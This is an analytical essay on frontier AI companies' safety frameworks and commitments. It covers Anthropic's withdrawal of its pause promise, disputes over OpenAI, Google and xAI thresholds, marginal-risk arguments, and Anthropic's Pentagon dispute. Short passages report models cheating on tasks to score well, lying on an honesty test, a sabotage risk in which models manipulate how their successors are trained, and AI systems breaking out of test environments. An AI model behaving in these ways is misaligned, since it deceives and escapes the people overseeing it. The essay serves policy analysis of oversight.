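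They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr recommended that nuclear power expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Engineers then build to the agreed limit. On one standard scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than once in every 10,000.

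Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept the vocabulary of this tradition but dropped the limits. A safety case, for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone must set the limit before the safety case can show that the system meets it. They say Google DeepMind reversed this order by using safety cases to produce the targets. An official who sees the familiar term may think a system has met a standard that nobody applied to it.

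A defender can reply that there was no established limit to replace. No regulator had said how often a general-purpose chatbot might help someone build a weapon, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that governments have yet to agree on acceptable risks from AI. The old scales are also hard to apply. Judged by failure rates in Anthropic's own tests, its first classifiers would sit at the lowest level of the engineers' scale, and its latest system would exceed the requirement for the highest. Neither comparison means much, because an attacker can search for a weak point and use it again and again, which isn't how a valve fails. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned from accidents, which is dangerous if one accident could be irreversible.

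The reply is much weaker for weapons and critical infrastructure, where strict standards already exist. If a defence ministry accepted a company's framework or general tests of a model's abilities instead of those standards, it would clearly be displacing them. Khlaaf and Myers West point to a US Department of Defense task force that chose to evaluate models' capabilities instead of building on traditional defence methods. This fits their argument, although the department may have had other reasons for its choice.

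The criticism of who decides how much risk is acceptable is well supported. The Seoul signatories had agreed to take outside advice on their thresholds, but when SaferAI looked for any sign that companies had sought such advice on how much risk to accept, almost all of them scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and industry forums.

### Did companies follow their frameworks?

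SaferAI graded documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what companies did in practice, using findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them.

The most disputed case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model would act against its developer's intentions. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work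 independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

If they are right, OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI is right, an important safeguard depended on something the company could not reliably measure, so outsiders had no good way to tell when the promise applied. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

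Google's case is also about interpretation. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it.

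The evidence against xAI is clearer because xAI had set a numerical threshold. In August 2025, it wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with coding models because they act more on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. Either the threshold led xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI just aimed to get the score below 50%.

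Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Its detailed commitments were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not legally binding. This kept Anthropic's legal obligations smaller than its voluntary ones. It did not breach either document, but it suggests that a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

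Gallagher concludes that if companies write their own rules, those rules will converge on the weakest ones. The four cases show pressure in that direction, but a watchdog naturally reports the worst examples, so the cases don't show how often companies comply. Independent auditors might find out, but most companies have not committed to regular external audits of whether they follow their frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has now given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

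Evidence that frameworks reduce risk is even scarcer. According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance remained limited.

### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike SaferAI, the institute considered research, testing and conduct as well as frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on preventing existential catastrophe. The institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but with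 "weak teeth". Its reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

The top of the institute's ranking is broadly like SaferAI's, although the institute campaigns on these risks and might be expected to mark strictly. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The two rankings differ on Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI placed almost level, with Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute similar disagreements with earlier scorecards to their own focus on written commitments, where Meta was more explicit about how it models risks and monitors released models.

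A third measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on openness. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The index added indicators and companies between the two years, which may explain part of the fall.

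Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measures how models behave instead of what companies promise. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two companies with the best frameworks also had the models that cheated least. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read, even though SaferAI gave Google's framework only 20%. These results can't show whether a better framework makes a model safer, because they cover so few companies and because money and skilled staff probably improve both the frameworks and the models.

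## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause in February 2026

Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, so its promise to pause mattered beyond Anthropic. The company dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

The new version omits the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its remaining promises.

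Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Some of these recommendations used to be its own commitments. The most demanding is to protect model weights from theft by state-level hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic also recommends that, at certain capability thresholds, developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

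The old policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower one applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it required the company to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic removed this threshold but kept the higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. It also dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy, without saying why. It added sabotage, the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how people train or deploy its successors.

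Anthropic promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also kept the official who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures.

The biggest addition is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate both the overall risk from its models and the marginal risk, and explain why it went ahead. The report also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable". The company will publicly grade its progress towards them.

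Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. This promise may rarely apply. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have.

### From an exception to the starting point

The old policy always contained an escape clause, but Anthropic had already loosened it in 2024.

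| Version | Where Anthropic starts | What competitors' behaviour changes | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Full safeguards for each level | It may loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain its reasons |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full safeguards for each level | It may lower them if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
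| 3.0 (February 2026) | ASL-3 protections and a few other commitments | It will adopt stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead | Explain its decision in a Risk Report, which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk was part of the reasoning |

Williams and Freund say the escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle even before 2026. The text supports this, but the conditions were very different. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a competitor was at or near a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. It would hold back if it had a clear lead, but Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety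 pledge as competition heats up* also reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

### Later revisions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, even when the policy does not require it. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling how much researchers get done. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

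Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has a separate part for its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the changes since the previous report, none of which restored the promise to pause. Anthropic revised two thresholds and adjusted the dates, redactions and review of the reports.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain. In an earlier version of the filing,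 Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed quickly when its progress sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

At this threshold, the old policy would have required much stronger protection of the model weights or a pause. The old thresholds applied to individual models, so a forecast alone might not have triggered them, but the forecast models would have. Under the new policy, Anthropic only has to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

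### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025. He says he wanted to fix flaws in the old one and was not responding to any recent discovery about the danger or the politics.

Karnofsky's argument begins with targets he considers unreachable. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model could greatly speed up AI research or substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of developing such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect was similar.

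Anthropic supports this with a RAND report that calls the highest security standard, Level 5, "currently not possible". But Anthropic moved a lower standard, Level 4, into its recommendations. The report is good evidence that no company could meet the strictest reading of the old policy, but it does not show that companies could not meet Level 4.

Karnofsky also says that unreachable targets distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could damage the company enormously. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The targets also gave little guidance to staff, who could pursue long shots that might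 produce extremely strong safeguards, or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

Later events partly support this testimony. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe, hidden and widespread tendency to act against its intentions, but that if they did have one, its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A company that had to prove its safeguards sufficient or stop would have found it hard to publish that second statement. The November announcement could also show candour, although Anthropic was selling shares and so had a legal reason to disclose the threshold.

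Anthropic could have protected its assessments from pressure without removing their consequences, by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar, according to Williams and Freund) and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky would have preferred an earlier requirement, but he says that outside review is still experimental and that independent reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and might become major donors to the organisations that could do the work. That is a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but it also shows how much the new policy depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

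He also argues that evidence of danger can stay ambiguous for a long time. In 2023, he imagined a threshold that companies would reach before they imposed serious risk, but late enough for their warnings to persuade governments. But the evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous more than nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, and he expects other dangers to stay in this "grey zone" for a long time too. A company can therefore reach a threshold that requires it to stop long before it can convince anyone else to stop.

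For this reason, he thinks a pause by one company would usually do little good. Some companies close behind Anthropic would take advantage of the pause, which might help them raise money and recruit staff. He expected that a company pausing alone in the political climate of February 2026 would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also suggests that the company leading the race is best placed to propose that everyone stop, just as a chess player who is ahead can credibly offer a draw. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situations, but he does not believe anyone can describe them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

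In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model for at least six weeks, which was a mild test of this forecast. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors did not panic, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. The political climate had also changed after several AI systems broke out of their test environments that summer.

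Karnofsky concludes that safety targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks jailbreak resistance was such a target and that protecting the model weights from states was not. Under the old policy, Anthropic based its targets on what would make the risk low. When it set targets for the Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether they could meet them.

Anthropic has met several of its new goals. By 2 April, it had launched the planned "moonshot" security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It also aimed, by 1 January 2027, to match the combined ability of all the outsiders in its reward programme to find jailbreaks, at least for its filters against chemical and biological weapons. In February, it had only moderate confidence that it could do this, but it completed the goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap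 Updates* (2026). Launching a project is easy, but the jailbreak goal was a real research problem. Still, Anthropic chose these goals and judged its own success, and a company can meet all such goals while the total risk goes up.

### The critics' yardstick was the promise

Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics since 2023, thought the company was right to abandon the old policy. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls it "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and says the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. But he thinks pausing because of the policy would have been a mistake, since it would have looked as if Anthropic had accidentally made a promise that took it out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

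But Habryka also thinks people who break promises should answer for it, even if breaking them is right. He says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Some said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. He had asked because he believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. These are his recollections of private conversations, so outsiders cannot check them, but some evidence is public. In 2023, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

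Some people inside Anthropic accept part of the criticism. Drake Thomas, an employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, felt something like grief for the original. He says that in 2023 and 2024, the text and many employees, including himself, made the policy seem much more ironclad than was justified. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism. Thomas and Habryka say that Karnofsky was consistent throughout. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

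The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a more serious charge, that Anthropic and its staff used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, the promise displaced stricter regulation, and Anthropic then withdrew it. Thomas replies that the aim was to make such commitments easier to turn into law. He says this failed partly because of politics and partly because nobody could set sensible thresholds years ahead, so it was lucky that no law had fixed them in place. Neither can show what governments would have done without the promise. But the charge holds even if no law was close to passing, as long as people who would have campaigned for one settled for less.

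Mowshowitz, who published his response in April, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly rewriting a rule just before a release. But he says the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He would no longer call anything in the policy a commitment. In his follow-up post on the details, he calls the policy "a plan of action" that depends on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He also thinks Anthropic should have spent years saying loudly that competition might force it to retreat. He argues that a company that blames a lack of political will needs to have tried hard to create it.

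Anthropic disclosed the change late. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025, though the board approved the changes only shortly before their release. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment. The change was only a proposal then, and companies rarely publish internal arguments, but for about a year people outside the company relied on a promise that some people at Anthropic were working to remove.

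Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected Anthropic to withdraw its promise. As far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to do something expensive for safety always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky asks people to notice that his cynicism keeps turning out to be right, and to judge by final outcomes because he thinks hopeful signs along the way prove little.

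His rule is too sweeping. Anthropic kept its promise of strong protections against misuse in 2025, although it loosened the security part of its ASL-3 standard just before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The record fits a narrower rule: Anthropic has kept promises that were moderately demanding and revised those that might have stopped it from training or releasing a model. This rule helps in judging how much to expect from the next promise, and it doesn't assume that the company is insincere.

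Few of these objections fall into the perfectionism trap, because Habryka and Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's conduct with what its own text and employees had led people to expect. Defenders of the change mostly replied that the new policy would have better results. Both sides can be right, since a company can do more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it and still owe an explanation for making it.

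### GovAI's assessment and the reaction of other companies

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and report more fully. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

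They still see a real loss. If Anthropic had released a model without the promised safeguards, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and defends going ahead anyway will not cause the same reaction. Mowshowitz reports that Chris Painter of METR similarly worried that, without a threshold that could halt development, danger might grow so gradually that no single moment would cause alarm.

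Some of GovAI's criticisms compare what Anthropic did with what it could feasibly have done. It could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise depends on what competitors do, and both would be a small burden compared with a pause. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic should have lobbied harder for strong rules if it believes that only regulation can solve the problem. These criticisms are the hardest for Anthropic to answer because its argument about the race does not apply to them.

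Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without reporting more in return. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from promises to pause. This is consistent with the fear but does not show that Anthropic's change caused the other retreats. Google DeepMind had already started to let comparisons with competitors influence its deployment decisions in 2025, and all these companies were under the same commercial pressure.

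Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this would make any frontier company pause for long on its own, so he thinks little was lost by admitting it. He hopes that other companies will copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and that outsiders will compare the quality of what each company publishes. He grants that nothing in the policy forces a company to make these documents good. His hope has some basis, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But companies may well copy the weaker promise first, because that is easier than writing a detailed report on their own models.

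### Can rivals' recklessness excuse a company's own risk?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to stop while others went ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". This marginal-risk defence sounds reasonable when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because withholding a second one may protect nobody.

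There is a strong moral objection to the withdrawal. Suppose a laboratory handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make its own conduct acceptable. Most people would say that both should stop.

The defence also leaves some of the risk for which no company takes responsibility. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the first such system has a 20% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one company builds it is 87.5%, so the total risk is 17.5%. If one company dropped out, the total would still be 15%, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only 2.5 percentage points. Those contributions add up to 7.5 points, leaving 10 points of the total risk unaccounted for.

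A careful company can reply that it should stay in the race because taking part makes the race safer. Suppose one of the three would have only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it came first, and every company that builds the system is equally likely to be first. The total risk is then about 13% if the careful company stays and 15% if it leaves.

But a company that is only slightly safer than its rivals can still increase the total risk, because each additional company makes it more likely that someone builds the system. In this example, the careful company reduces the total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 11.4%, a little over half that of its rivals. With more rivals, the margin can be smaller. The example also assumes that the careful company does not affect how its rivals behave. If its presence makes them hurry, it has to be even safer. Nolan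 reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that the company pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

The marginal-risk defence can therefore justify staying in the race, but only for a company that remains much safer than its competitors. It is a poor reason to drop safeguards to keep up, because that shrinks the safety advantage that justified staying in. Mowshowitz similarly writes that "reality does not grade on a curve". A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would at least stop companies from treating one another's latest releases as the new baseline.

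The defence is weakest where companies might reach an agreement. Anthropic officially explains safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept restraint if the others did. The natural solution is a clear offer to stop if named competitors stop too. Mowshowitz thinks that if this was the real condition, Anthropic should have said so from the beginning, because that would have given others a reason to join. Karnofsky doubts the explanation because he believes some companies would happily overtake a rival that paused, whatever it offered. He also worries about burdensome promises that depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic cannot check. If he is right, voluntary offers will not be enough and only governments can slow everyone down, which makes Anthropic's efforts to get regulation more important.

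### Who gets the blame

The promise to pause had no legal force. Mowshowitz argues that only the prospect of people getting angry held Anthropic to it. Karnofsky cites much the same anger as a reason to make fewer rigid promises. He is frustrated that people treated the first policy as a "sacred cow", and he wants them to ask whether a change is good instead of presuming that any loosening is dishonourable.

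A reader of Mowshowitz's post had lost all faith in Anthropic's statements, but was distressed that people punished it more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". That description is unfair to OpenAI, which has a safety framework and has paused some of its own work, but the concern about incentives is sound. In November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

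Suppose that a company gains 10 units of goodwill by making a promise and loses 20 if it breaks it, while a company that promises nothing gains and loses nothing. The company benefits on average from making the promise only if its chance of breaking it is below 50%, which discourages empty promises. If critics double the penalty to 40, the limit falls to 25%, and companies will also avoid ambitious promises that they had a fair chance of keeping. If there is no penalty, a company gains from making any promise, even one it expects to break.

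Critics could also penalise companies that promise nothing. If that penalty were 5 units and the penalty for a broken promise stayed at 20, a company would benefit from making a promise with up to a 75% chance of breaking it. More companies would then make promises, but more of the promises would be worthless.

Judging a company's conduct separately from its honesty works better. A company that cuts its risk in half after promising to cut it by 90% has broken its word, but it has still done more than a competitor that promised nothing and cut nothing. Scorecards that combine several criteria already do this. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticised Anthropic's retreat but still gave it the highest grade.

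How a company breaks a promise should matter too. If critics react just as angrily to a withdrawal announced in advance as to a secret breach, companies have less reason to announce anything. Mowshowitz makes this distinction, crediting Anthropic for its candour while holding it to the promise. Because the new policy contains so few firm commitments, outsiders will need to watch what the company does. For example, Anthropic would deserve more criticism for quietly dropping a goal from its Roadmap than for trying to meet one and failing.

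### The predictions of 2023

By the end of 2026, events had tested most of the forecasts and hopes from the original dispute.

| Source | Prediction or hope | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | More than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks | Mostly held |
| METR | Criticism and experience would improve policies | Anthropic reports more about risk but promises less | Mixed |
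| Campos | Companies would not adopt ambitious policies without government intervention | Anthropic withdrew the most ambitious part of its policy | Mostly held |
| Hubinger and Christiano | Voluntary policies would make binding regulation easier | California, New York and the EU require frameworks, but not pauses | Partly held |
| Karnofsky | With strong political support, company policies would become a legal minimum | The support had not appeared by February 2026 | Untested |
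| Campos | Companies would lobby for a weak version and governments would probably accept it | The laws mostly require what leading companies already did | Held for governments; the lobbying needs separate evidence |
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 requirements would be difficult and would constrain it | They led to major work on classifiers and security | Mostly held |
| Habryka | The ASL-3 security requirements would never force a pause | They never did | Held |
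| A reader of Hubinger's post | Companies would reinterpret their promises when it mattered and press on | Anthropic openly rewrote its promise, then delayed training without any obligation to | Partly held |

Habryka's success alone proves little, but the dates of Anthropic's changes are more informative. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold along with the promise to pause. Work on the new policy had started a year earlier, so Opus 4.6 did not cause the change. But both times, Anthropic relaxed a requirement shortly before it might have applied, as sceptics had predicted.

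Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about 0%. Hubinger now agrees that people should put less weight on the theory behind these policies.

Nobody had predicted that Anthropic would drop its promise and then slow down anyway. In April, Mowshowitz pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Amodei says that holding back models has led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six weeks is not very long, but Anthropic has said it may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

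## Anthropic's two limits on military use of Claude

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to drop two limits on military use of Claude. They barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill people without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk heavy losses to keep some limits, but much weaker evidence that these limits made anyone safer.

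### From a contract negotiation to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

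Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. As models improve, the first reason may disappear, but the second gets stronger.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said many other vendors had never raised them. He warned that if Anthropic did not give way, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin notes that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential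 to national security instead of as a threat to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like Hegseth's to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. The talks continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

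### What other companies accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions that one other AI company had already indicated it would accept "all lawful uses", and that another was inclined to.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". His remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI's terms would prevent, because he was describing a rival that had just made the deal he had refused. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, says that OpenAI and xAI offered looser terms than Anthropic. But he adds that the Pentagon accepted termination conditions from OpenAI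 that it had called intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. If so, the Pentagon objected at least partly to Anthropic itself rather than to the terms.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic two to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The table draws on Lin's order and two legal summaries of the appeals ruling, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

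| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate one |
| Does the Pentagon have to show bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation and the wider ban were unlawful | The other designation stands |

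The disagreement about motive affects how much of Anthropic's losses to attribute to the two limits. If Lin is right, Anthropic suffered for speaking out, and a company that kept the same limits quietly might have lost only a contract. If the appeals court is right, refusing the clause was enough to cause those losses.

Lin's order still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its activities involving Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

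On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

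### What the limits allowed

Anthropic's public usage policy is much stricter than its terms for the military. Anthropic says in its complaint that the public policy forbids using Claude to design weapons, exploit cyber vulnerabilities or watch others without their consent. The military version of Claude refuses fewer requests, and Anthropic says its uses include offensive cyber operations, intelligence analysis and support for military operations. Anthropic also cites an NBC report that the company would allow the military to use its systems for missile defence.

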